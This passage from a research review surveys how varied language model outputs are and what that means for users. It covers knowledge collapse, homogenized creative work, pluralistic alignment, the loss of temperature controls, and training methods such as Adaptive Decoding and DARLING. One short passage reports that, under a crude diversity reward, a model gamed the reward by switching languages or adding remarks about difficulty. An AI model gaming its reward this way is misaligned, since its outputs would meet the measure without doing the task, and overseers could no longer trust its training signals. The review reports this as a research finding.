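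Wright and colleagues found that models cover fewer claims than search does. This supports the account, because a population that switches from search to models could encounter a narrower range of information. But they also found that models have become broader over time, which counts against it. They warn that this could change if text written by models comes to dominate the web pages that search and retrieval depend on. They measured what models write rather than what people know, so they didn't observe a collapse in what people know.

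A second theory, which doesn't depend on models giving similar answers, is that AI advice can reduce shared knowledge by giving people less reason to learn. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of investing. People who study how to invest learn what suits their own circumstances, but they also learn about markets in general, which adds to the knowledge everyone shares. If an AI system gives them good personal advice, they have less reason to study. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows mathematically that general knowledge can eventually vanish if people cut their effort sharply enough and the advice is accurate enough. More varied answers might not prevent this, because the cause is that people stop learning.

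*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that that collapse follows only when both conditions hold, and that under other assumptions capable AI and a healthy stock of shared knowledge can coexist. It disputes popular accounts that describe the collapse as mathematically guaranteed. In the model, better ways for people to pool what they learn always help. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a separate theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that replacing several specialized AI systems with a single global one worsens learning on at least one subject.

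The experimental evidence comes from models learning from one another, not from people. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, repeatedly retrained small language models on text that the models had written. They divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models, then pooled and redistributed the output after each of ten rounds. The single model did best at first because it had the most text to learn from, but then deteriorated quickly. Four models had the best average over the ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with human writing, or sampling at temperature 1, reduced the single model's losses but didn't remove the advantage of having several models.

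Hodel and West's main experiments used models with about 125 million parameters, far smaller than current chatbots. They scored the models on predicting Wikipedia text, which tests accuracy more than the range of ideas. Commercial developers can also choose and filter their training text, and human writing continues to accumulate alongside model output.

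## Studies of people: what groups lose and what individual users want

The narrow range of models' output matters more if people carry it into their own work. Experiments in which people write or brainstorm with AI suggest that they do, but that the average effect is small. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 measurements from 19 studies that compared people who used AI with people who worked alone. Their statistical model accounted for measurements that came from the same study.

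Work made with AI was more alike than unaided work, by 0.334 standard deviations on average, according to the conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). Suppose each piece is scored on its similarity to the rest of its group, and the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. A random piece made with AI would then score higher than a random unaided piece about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI made no difference.

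The effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). It was weaker in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. A company that wants many solutions to one problem may therefore lose more than the common view of creative work suggests.

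Some of the studies compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. These also showed a small loss of variety, though other changes over those years could have contributed. A few others found that people's ideas stayed more alike on later tasks done without AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary.

They also argue that an effect too subtle to notice in one person's work may matter when millions of people use similar systems. The measurements compare people with one another, so average similarity doesn't rise just because the group gets bigger. It rises when a larger share of the group uses AI. If one writer in ten uses AI, both writers have used it in 1 percent of pairs. That rises to 25 percent if half use it and 81 percent if nine in ten do. If AI-assisted work resembles other AI-assisted work but not unaided work, most of the loss will come only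 after AI use is common.

### Individual gains and shared losses

An earlier experiment shows why individual writers may have little reason to avoid AI. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had been offered help. The table compares the two groups with AI to the writers who worked alone.

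| Measure | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suits the audience and could become a book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, from 0 to 100 | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The increases in similarity amount to about a tenth of the range among the unaided stories, which was only 8.1 points. Access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7 percent among people who scored low on a word test of creativity, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

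Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories. Their reasoning resembles the earlier argument about firms that share a hiring algorithm. But the experiment doesn't show that anyone was worse off, because the writers weren't competing for readers. Each rater also read only six stories, two on each of three topics, so they had little chance to notice repetition. An editor who read hundreds of submissions might find the same stories less novel.

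A more varied model would help if the sameness came from the text it supplied, but not if using AI changed how people write. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tried to separate these causes. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short opinion essays: 100 alone, 100 with the base model GPT-3 and 100 with the post-trained model InstructGPT. When a writer pressed Tab, the model offered five continuations. Writers accepted one about 70 percent of the time, and each model wrote about a third of the text in the essays it helped with.

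Padmakumar and He then compared the main points of essays on the same topic. The average word overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. InstructGPT's five suggestions also overlapped almost twice as much as GPT-3's, although both models ran at temperature 0.9. The points writers contributed themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, so the added similarity came mainly from InstructGPT's text.

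A newer experiment suggests that AI can also affect people's own ideas. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, by Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues, 68 pairs of people and 72 people each paired with GPT-4o took turns listing uses for objects and writing stories. The pairs with GPT-4o listed about 12 uses per object and the human pairs about 10, according to Beaty in *Q&A: Are humans or AI better creative partners?* (McAuliffe, 2026). GPT-4o's ideas averaged 13 words, while people's averaged three. Once the researchers accounted for length, the pairs with GPT-4o were no more original than the human pairs.

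People's own ideas were also less varied when they worked with GPT-4o than when they worked with another person, and the gap grew over the session. Lai suggests that people may have been less engaged with a chatbot partner. But the experiment had no group that worked alone, so GPT-4o may have narrowed people's ideas or human partners may have broadened them. The 72 people with an AI partner also all had the same one, while the human partners had different experiences to draw on.

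### How people use the suggestions

In many of these experiments, people had little control over the model and no reward for standing out. Jo and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI* that such designs may exaggerate the loss of variety. They asked 200 people to write a story of 250 to 350 words. Half wrote alone, and half could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. Within each half, some participants could earn a bonus for originality and the others for technical quality.

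Nearly all participants with AI asked for a complete draft at least once, and the drafts were very similar. Many opened with "I woke up". In the group with AI and an originality bonus, the average embedding similarity was 0.39 for first drafts and 0.26 for finished stories. Stories by people who worked alone for the same bonus scored 0.22, so revision removed about three quarters of the gap. The finished stories written with AI were about as varied in wording as the unaided ones, but they were still more alike on most embedding measures.

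Among people who used AI, those with the originality bonus wrote more varied stories than those with the quality bonus. They copied less of the model's text and spent more time prompting it, but the extra prompting didn't seem to add variety. People who used little of the model's text wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI. That comparison is weaker evidence, because participants chose how much to copy and may have differed in other ways.

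The groups differed in more than the bonus. Jo and Raghavan told one group it was entering a competition with thousands of submissions and the other it was completing a first assignment for a writing class. All participants planned their stories before they could use AI, which probably preserved some variety in the plots.

The way a tool helps people write also affects how varied their ideas are. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports an experiment with 486 people in which a model either rewrote their ideas or helped develop them through questions or suggestions. Both approaches improved quality, but rewriting made the ideas less varied and left people feeling less ownership of them, while questions and suggestions preserved both variety and ownership. A second experiment with 640 people supported these findings. A developer can therefore protect some variety without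 changing the temperature by leaving more of the writing to the user.

None of these experiments shows how varied a model's suggestions should be. Most used a single model that newer ones have since replaced, and the tasks were short, at about 15 minutes for each of Padmakumar and He's essays and 25 minutes for Jo and Raghavan's story. The comparison of GPT-3 with InstructGPT comes closest to testing a more varied model, but those two models differ in many other ways. A better test would give two groups the same model, instructed to make similar suggestions to one group and quite different ones to the other, and compare the quality and variety of the finished work.

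### What users say they want

There is little direct evidence about whether users want varied or repeatable answers. Zhang and colleagues, who built NoveltyBench, suggest that someone who asks for a car recommendation may want the same answer each time, and they call for studies of how expectations differ between kinds of prompt. The interviews in *Beyond One Output* covered when a wide range of outputs is desirable, but all 13 participants were researchers who had worked with language models, and ten were PhD students.

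*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) reports that showing people several responses instead of one had no statistically significant effect on how trustworthy, reliable or humanlike they found the system. In interviews, however, participants said they compared the responses to check them. They didn't always take disagreement between responses as a bad sign, and some valued different perspectives on subjective matters. This fits the common view, although comparing responses from the same model can miss an error they all share.

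Other studies measure trust rather than preference. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people relied less on a model's inconsistent responses than on its consistent ones. That can be useful if inconsistency alerts them to a mistake. But *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) warns that conflicting security advice in different sessions may confuse people and lead them to protect themselves less well. For example, a model might tell someone to change a password regularly in one session and to leave it alone in the next.

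Developers also can't easily predict how consistent users will find a set of responses. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,976 people rate how similar pairs of responses were in meaning. Four common automatic measures had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 with the ratings overall. For real chatbot requests, the correlations were 0.51 to 0.70, depending on the model and the measure. A user who wants consistency could therefore get responses that seem quite different from each other if the developer relies on one of these measures.

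None of these studies asked a large group of ordinary users, for each kind of task, whether they would want the same answer or a new one if they repeated a request. A developer who sets a diversity target for users is therefore mostly guessing.

### How much people differ from one another

Even a reliable average would suit many users badly. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three were written to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between. The fourth was an ordinary response from the model Llama 3.3 70B.

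The main analysis used two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. People's average choices clustered around the middle, but in every country a substantial share of people leaned towards each of the four combinations of values.

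The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models at temperature 1. In English, almost all the models had average scores on the secular and self-expression side. Zhang, Milli and colleagues conclude that the models' responses matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

The researchers calculated that figure by taking the lowest model score on each scale and counting the people who scored at least that high on both, so it doesn't show that the other 59 percent disliked the models' answers. They also left out every choice of the ordinary Llama response, though those choices are the best evidence that people were satisfied with a model's default. Some of the spread among people is also due to chance. If the prompts were split evenly between the two scales, each person saw about seven per scale. Someone who chose among the three written responses at random would then typically land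 about 0.15 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale.

But chance can't explain why nearly all the models were on the same side of both scales. A higher temperature didn't consistently help either. When the researchers sampled sets of four responses to a prompt at temperature 1, only 15 percent of the sets included a response expressing traditional values, and 30 percent included one expressing survival values. When they instead asked for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single request, the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

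This also matters for training, because people can choose only among the responses they are offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained Llama models to favor particular values. Models trained on independent samples did little better than the originals, while those trained on examples from the single-request method expressed the chosen value better than the originals in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries.

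### Three ways to serve people who disagree

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can reflect these differences. Two are Overton and distributional pluralism, terms that come from this paper. The third, steerable pluralism, means that a model can faithfully answer from a specified outlook, such as a set of values or a school of thought. The table applies all three to the earlier example of a town split 70 to 30 in favor of a bypass.

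| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Within one response | Across users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents both sides to everyone | Several views | Much the same |
| Steerable | Answers from the outlook the user specifies | One view | Differs by outlook |
| Distributional | Argues for the bypass 70 percent of the time | One view | Differs by chance |

Each kind of pluralism suits different uses. Overton pluralism helps a resident who is still deciding how to vote, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A popular misconception could pass the second test. They acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

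Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate the town's opinions, but it is a poor way to advise a resident, who would get only one side of the argument, chosen at random. The developer must also choose which population to match, and the model will express a harmful view more often if more people in that population hold it.

Steerable pluralism suits a campaigner who asks for help with a speech against the bypass. It is also the only one of the three that gives each user a consistent outlook while giving different users different answers.

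### Choosing a level for each user

A service can find out what a user wants in at least four ways.

- The user can set an explicit control. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes a new word that users can add to a prompt to get more varied responses. The researchers trained it on pairs of answers from a series of requests for another response, teaching the model to prefer the later answer in each pair. In a number-guessing game, the word made the guesses more varied and the model much more likely to find the right number. But users have to know that they want variety, and a guessing game says little about stories.
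- The service can ask a question, such as "Do you want one recommendation or several?" This avoids a guess about the user, but it takes time and becomes annoying if the service asks before every answer.
- It can show several options at once and let the user choose. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) explores this approach for blind and low-vision people, who may be unable to check a description against the picture. If one description mentions a red warning light and another doesn't, the user knows to ask someone. The cost is the extra listening.
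- It can infer a preference from past behavior. Community Alignment could help developers build such systems, because half of its contributors had at least 26 conversations each. A user's history may still mislead. Someone who always accepts the first story idea may like it or may simply be in a hurry.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a person who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Suppose 60 percent of users prefer a secular reply, 40 percent prefer one that draws on their faith, and each user writes twice.

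| How the service chooses the reply | Replies that suit the user | Users who get the same kind of reply both times | Effective number of kinds across users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular for everyone | 60% | 100% | 1 |
| At random, in proportions 60/40 | 52% | 52% | 1.96 |
| By the preference the user has stated | 100% | 100% | 1.96 |
| By a stored guess, right for 80% of each group | 80% | 100% | 1.99 |

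Drawing at random and following each user's stated preference produce the same variety across users, but only following the preference gives each person consistent replies. The service can store the preference and add it to each later request. This method doesn't need a high temperature, and the wording can still vary between replies.

Using the stored guess is better than giving everyone a secular reply only if the guess is right more than 60 percent of the time. A wrong guess affects every reply to that user, so one user in five keeps getting unsuitable replies while grieving. A service that infers preferences should therefore show users what it has stored and let them correct it.

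The most obvious danger of inferring what users want is stereotyping. A service might assume that a user in India wants a religious reply and a user in France a secular one. The survey is good evidence against doing this, because people within each of the five countries differed widely. When users state their preferences, the service doesn't have to guess, but it can still stereotype them. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe, and a model told only that a user is religious may write like a caricature of a believer.

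Personalization can also lead a model to tell people what they want to hear. Sorensen and colleagues' distinction between correct and reasonable answers partly guards against this. If a religious user with type 1 diabetes asks whether prayer can replace insulin, the model can acknowledge the user's faith but must say that insulin is essential. The distinction is less useful when reasonable people disagree. A user who always gets arguments for their own side may never see the best case against it. Padmakumar and He cite earlier experiments in which writing with a model that favored one side shifted the opinions people expressed. For disputed questions, presenting the main views is therefore a safer default, unless the user asks for help arguing one of them.

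A personal diversity level can also give people unequal access to information. If two people ask how to manage chronic pain, the one who usually prefers short answers might see one treatment while the other sees six. The first person may never learn of the treatment that would have worked best. Letting users set the level themselves doesn't fully solve this, because some won't find the setting or won't realize what a low level leaves out. Experience with AI may not be enough either, since Jo and Raghavan found that people with more of it tended to copy more of the AI's text and so wrote more similar stories.

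The service could reduce the gap by giving everyone the same essential facts and applying the user's preference only to the rest. The person who likes short answers would still get the name of each main treatment and any serious risks, with less detail. None of these studies measured how often personalization withholds useful information. A developer can test for this by sending the same question from several user profiles and checking which facts are missing from each reply.

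## Trials and deployed settings that choose a level for each task

Developers can match variety to the task only with the controls that model providers offer. The best-known control is temperature. In 2024, Dhuliawala and colleagues cited guides from Anthropic and Google on choosing a temperature for each task. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest providers, have stopped accepting the temperature setting on several of their leading models.

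### What developers can still set

Anthropic removed developers' control over sampling in steps. In October 2025, it told them not to set both temperature and top-p on Claude Sonnet 4.5. From April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 returned an error if a request changed either setting from its default, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), which recommends using the prompt to guide the style of the output instead. Agentpedia's *API Migration* reported the same rule for Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Claude 5 Sonnet followed in June, though requests that include these settings still go through and the settings have no effect, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. This is arguably worse than an error, because a developer who sets the temperature to 0 may not notice that the model is still sampling as usual.

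Similarly, Pouyanpi (2025) noted in *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models* that, as of December 2025, o1, o3 and most of the GPT-5 series accepted only a temperature of 1. These are OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature setting if the developer turned reasoning off. In the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, one developer complained that GPT-5 also lacked the presence penalty, a setting that discourages a model from reusing tokens.

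That exception doesn't help with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models whose reasoning can't be turned off, unlike GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many providers' models, warned the same month that OpenAI rejects requests to Astra that set a temperature. According to CometAPI's Japanese-language overview, *GPT-6 Astra の概要*, OpenAI also advises developers to remove the setting that returns the probabilities of alternative tokens. Without those probabilities, a service can't record how close the model came to choosing a different token.

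Long outputs may partly explain these restrictions, because a model that writes thousands of tokens has more chances to loop at temperature 0 or produce broken text at high temperatures.

Developers can still ask for variety in the prompt, which worked much better than adjusting the temperature for stories and advice. The restrictions matter more to developers who used a low temperature to reduce variety.

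### Why businesses want repeatable text

One such use is safety screening. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can ask a model to check messages before they reach a chatbot or a user. It set the temperature to 0.001 for these checks so the same message would nearly always get the same verdict. When OpenAI's reasoning models rejected that setting, Pouyanpi changed the software to leave it out for those models, so their checks run at temperature 1. The coding editor Cursor had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.7. Its staff explained in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400* that the editor was still sending a temperature that the model no longer accepted.

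Regulated businesses have further reasons to want repeatable text. Suppose a bank uses a model to write letters explaining why it has refused a loan. A tester who finds a wrong explanation needs to reproduce it, then confirm that a change to the prompt fixed it and that the improvement wasn't due to chance. An auditor may want to reconstruct a letter a year later. The bank may also have to show that it gives two customers with identical files the same reasons.

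Temperature 0 never fully met these needs. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* reports Anthropic's statement that the setting never guaranteed identical outputs, which is consistent with the 80 different texts about Richard Feynman. Even perfect repeatability covers only identical prompts. If one applicant's file says "self-employed" and another's says "freelance", the model may consistently give the two applicants different reasons. A new version of the model can also change every letter at once.

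A model can give more repeatable answers than another and still be right less often. On Jain and colleagues' hard factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent at temperature 0 than GPT-4o, averaging 1.06 different answers out of five, but on the main set it was right 17 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for GPT-4o. Claude may have declined to guess more often, which would be a useful kind of consistency.

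The bank can meet some of these needs without controlling the model's randomness. If it stores every letter with the prompt and model version, the auditor can read the original instead of trying to recreate it. If ordinary software selects the reasons for refusal and the model only puts them into sentences, applicants with identical files get the same reasons.

Testing a model that samples its answers requires many outputs. If 1 percent of letters contain a particular error, a tester has a 1 percent chance of finding it in one letter, a 63 percent chance in 100 letters and a 95 percent chance in 300. Checking many letters takes more work than checking one fixed output per prompt, but it measures what customers will receive.

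### Learning a temperature for each request

A provider can still vary the temperature internally. Dhuliawala and colleagues built Adaptive Decoding to do this. Most earlier systems adjusted the temperature by hand-written rules. As far as the researchers knew, Adaptive Decoding was the first to learn the temperature from preferences between responses.

The researchers attached a small network to Llama 3 8B and left the model itself unchanged. The network reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, the same list of numbers from which the model computes its scores for the next token. It assigns a probability to each of six temperatures: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The system uses the most probable temperature for the whole response. In a second version, the network chooses a new temperature before every token.

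Training has four steps:

1. For each prompt, the system writes 16 responses, drawing temperatures according to the network's current probabilities.
2. It scores the responses. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, and a reward model scores everything else.
3. It keeps the best and worst responses and notes the temperature that produced each.
4. It adjusts the network to make the first temperature more probable relative to the second.

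The last step reduces a quantity called the loss:

L = −ln σ(β ln P(τ₁) − β ln P(τ₂))

Here P(τ₁) is the network's probability for the temperature behind the better response, and P(τ₂) is its probability for the one behind the worse response. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. With β at 1, the formula simplifies to

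L = −ln [P(τ₁) / (P(τ₁) + P(τ₂))]

Suppose the best response to a prompt came from temperature 0.6 and the worst from 0.2. If the network starts by giving each of the six temperatures a probability of 1/6, the loss is −ln(1/2), or 0.69. If training raises the probability of 0.6 to 0.30 and lowers that of 0.2 to 0.10, the loss falls to −ln(0.75), or 0.29. The formula doesn't include the wording of the responses, so this training changes only the choice of temperature.

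A single pair is weak evidence about which temperature is better, since a poor setting can produce a good story by luck. Suppose that a temperature of 0.6 beats 0.2 in 70 percent of their pairings over many similar prompts. The loss is then lowest when the network makes 0.6 about 2.3 times as probable as 0.2 (0.7/0.3). Because the system always uses the most probable temperature, even a modest advantage in training can determine the setting for every similar request.

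Training needs the worse response in each pair as well as the better one. High temperatures produced the most winners on every task, even mathematics, probably because more varied responses are more likely to be either the best or the worst in a group. When the researchers trained a network on the winners alone, the system solved 78.9 percent of the GSM8K word problems. When they trained it on both winners and losers, it solved 81.6 percent, the same as greedy decoding.

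### How much the learned temperature helped

Dhuliawala and colleagues trained one network on 1,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 requests for stories and 2,000 mixed prompts from the UltraFeedback collection. It learned to choose low temperatures for mathematics, high ones for stories and mostly medium ones for the mixed prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons its responses won against those from a fixed temperature, with ties counting as half a win. A score of 50 means the two did equally well.

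| Fixed temperature | Mathematics | Stories | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.7 | 58.8 | 53.1 |
| 0.2 | 51.1 | 57.3 | 53.4 |
| 0.4 | 51.1 | 57.1 | 50.8 |
| 0.6 | 51.4 | 56.7 | 52.2 |
| 0.8 | 51.4 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| 1 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 54.9 |

The system beat every fixed temperature on every task. The differences in the mathematics column look small because the two methods usually tie, with both getting a problem right or both getting it wrong. A win rate of 51.8 percent there means the system's solve rate was 3.6 percentage points higher.

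However, a developer who knows the task in advance could do almost as well by setting the temperature to 0 for mathematics and 1 for stories. The system won 50.7 percent of comparisons against the first setting and 52.1 percent against the second. Chance could explain either margin, since the test had 1,319 mathematics problems and 1,000 stories. A learned temperature is therefore most useful to a service that receives every kind of request and can't sort them in advance.

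The version that chooses a temperature for every token did worse. On stories, it won 47.3 percent of comparisons with a fixed temperature of 1, and on mixed prompts it lost narrowly to four of the six fixed settings. This approach makes most sense when a request needs precision in some places and freedom in others, such as a new episode about Ziggy the toad in which his color must stay the same.

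To test this, the researchers asked for stories in which every sentence began with a word starting with "Ab". On average, the network set a temperature of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the rest. Compared with a fixed temperature of 1, it won 88 percent of comparisons on following the rule but only 32 percent on the reward model's score for the story. In the researchers' sample story, three of the ten sentences break the rule, beginning with "Around", "Amidst" and "And".

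A reward model scored every story in these tests, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the stories. It also scored each story on its own, so a story's score didn't depend on how similar it was to the others. The system learned to use high temperatures for stories because individual stories scored higher that way. If stories from greedy decoding had scored higher, training would have pushed the system towards temperature 0, and users who sent the same request would have received much the same story. Adaptive Decoding is therefore a way to improve individual responses, and any variety across responses is a side effect.

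### Rewarding quality and variety together

A reward that targets variety has to compare responses with one another. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), which uses such a reward to train the language model itself and does not adjust the temperature. Three of the researchers behind DARLING had earlier helped build Adaptive Decoding.

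The model generates several responses to the same prompt. A reward model scores the quality of each, and a classifier trained on human judgements identifies which ones mean the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity.

In the researchers' example, two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity score is 2/3. The other two jokes differ from all the rest and score 1. The table adds invented quality scores. Training makes a response more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. The last two columns show the direction and strength of this change.

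| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Push from quality alone | Push with DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "bug" joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.175 | +0.025 |
| Second "bug" joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.175 | +0.025 |
| Good joke on another theme | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.075 | +0.225 |
| Garbled joke | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.425 | −0.275 |

Training that rewards only quality mostly reinforces the "bug" jokes. DARLING, which multiplies quality by how unusual an answer is, reinforces the good joke on another theme most and still discourages the garbled one. Multiplying the two scores matters most where a program can check the answer. A wrong solution to a math problem has a quality of 0, so its reward is 0 however unusual it is.

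Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real chatbot prompts and compared DARLING with training on quality alone. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judged responses against a reference model's. The last column shows the number of functionally different responses out of ten on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No further training | 31.9% | 5.3 |
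| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality alone | 48.7% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No further training | 44.6% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Quality alone | 73.3% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.3 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the smaller model's variety. DARLING kept that variety and also produced better individual responses, according to the judge. The researchers suggest that a model finds better answers when training encourages exploration. In competition mathematics, where answers can be checked without a judge, DARLING raised single-answer accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one, compared with training on quality alone. It raised the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

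Part of the gain in variety came from a second change. The standard method divides each push by the spread of rewards within the group, and DARLING does not. If two equally good jokes score 0.80 and 0.81 because of noise in the reward model, dividing by the spread makes that gap count as much as a real difference in quality. When DARLING included this step, the smaller model gave 3.4 different responses instead of 5.5. Removing the step from training on quality alone raised the count only from 2.1 to 2.3, so DARLING's result depended on both changes.

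The wrong measure of difference can do harm. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other response, the model learned to game the reward on mathematics problems by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its single answers were also slightly less accurate than after training on quality alone.

The classifier has limits too. In one example, a user asks which store to check first for a leather wallet and wants a single suggestion without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but added several lines of reasons each time. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, even though the user had asked not to hear the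 reasons.

### Task-specific judges

DARLING rewards different answers on every kind of prompt, including those with only one right answer. Jain and colleagues tried to correct this in a preliminary experiment by replacing DARLING's classifier with GPT-4o, which judged differences between answers using the definition for each of their eight task categories. In principle, the reward could then favor varied plots for a story and a single answer to a factual question.

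The table shows the number of different responses out of five from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, after training on real chatbot prompts.

| Category | Original model | Quality alone | DARLING | DARLING with task-specific judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Problem with one solution | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Encyclopedia question | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
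| Creative writing | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

The task-specific judge produced the most variety in the last four rows, where Jain and colleagues want it. But GPT-4o also did the counting for this table, so the model may have learned to produce differences that GPT-4o counts but a reader doesn't notice.

The method failed on the task in the first row. Jain and colleagues write that the new judge lets the method suppress variety where sameness is better, but it only reduced the number of answers from 4.3 to 3.9, compared with 1.5 for the original model. The diversity reward isn't the main cause, because training on quality alone raised the number to 4.0. One possible explanation is that the original model often declined to answer, and the reward model scored confident guesses higher. The original model's consistency was of little use anyway, since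 it answered only about 3 percent of the main set of these questions correctly.

Instructions worked better than training here. Given a task-specific instruction to write five responses in one reply, the same Llama model averaged 1.2 different answers to each question that had one right answer, though it could again copy its first answer.

### Training on a word game

Training for creativity can also affect accuracy on other tasks. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on a simplified version of Codenames, a word-association game in which one player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words on the board and away from the others. The clue "platform", for example, could link "chair", "altar" and "stage". The researchers chose the game because it calls for unusual associations but has a clear result,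 so training needs no human ratings of creativity.

The reward for a clue is the share of target words the partner picks, minus the share of other words the partner picks, minus the share of guesses that aren't on the board. If there are four targets and three other words, and the partner picks three targets and one other word, the reward is 3/4 − 1/3 − 0, or about 0.42.

The effects depended on the size of the model. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, mostly by small amounts. When it listed unrelated nouns 100 times, the share of distinct nouns rose from 26 to 28 percent. Its accuracy fell from 80 to 67 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 2 points on a test of graduate-level science. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, became more accurate on the same competition, rising from 43 to 57 percent, but its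 share of distinct nouns fell from 20 to 10 percent.

Deshpande and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precision and diversity whose direction depends on scale. The evidence for the largest model's loss of precision is weak. The fall amounts to four of the competition's 30 problems, and the model's score on the 2025 competition didn't change. The researchers also didn't compare Codenames with another training task, so some of the effects may come from reinforcement learning in general.

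After training, the largest model got worse at Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups, although the puzzle resembles Codenames. The model reasoned for longer, and its violations of the rule against putting a word in two groups rose from seven to 17. Deshpande and colleagues advise against using their models where factual accuracy is critical, such as in medical advice or legal reasoning.

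### When the system misjudges the task

Fixed settings, learned temperatures and training rewards differ in what they can change and in who decides how much variety is right.

| Approach | What it can change | Who sets the target | Effect of misjudging the task |
|---|---|---|---|
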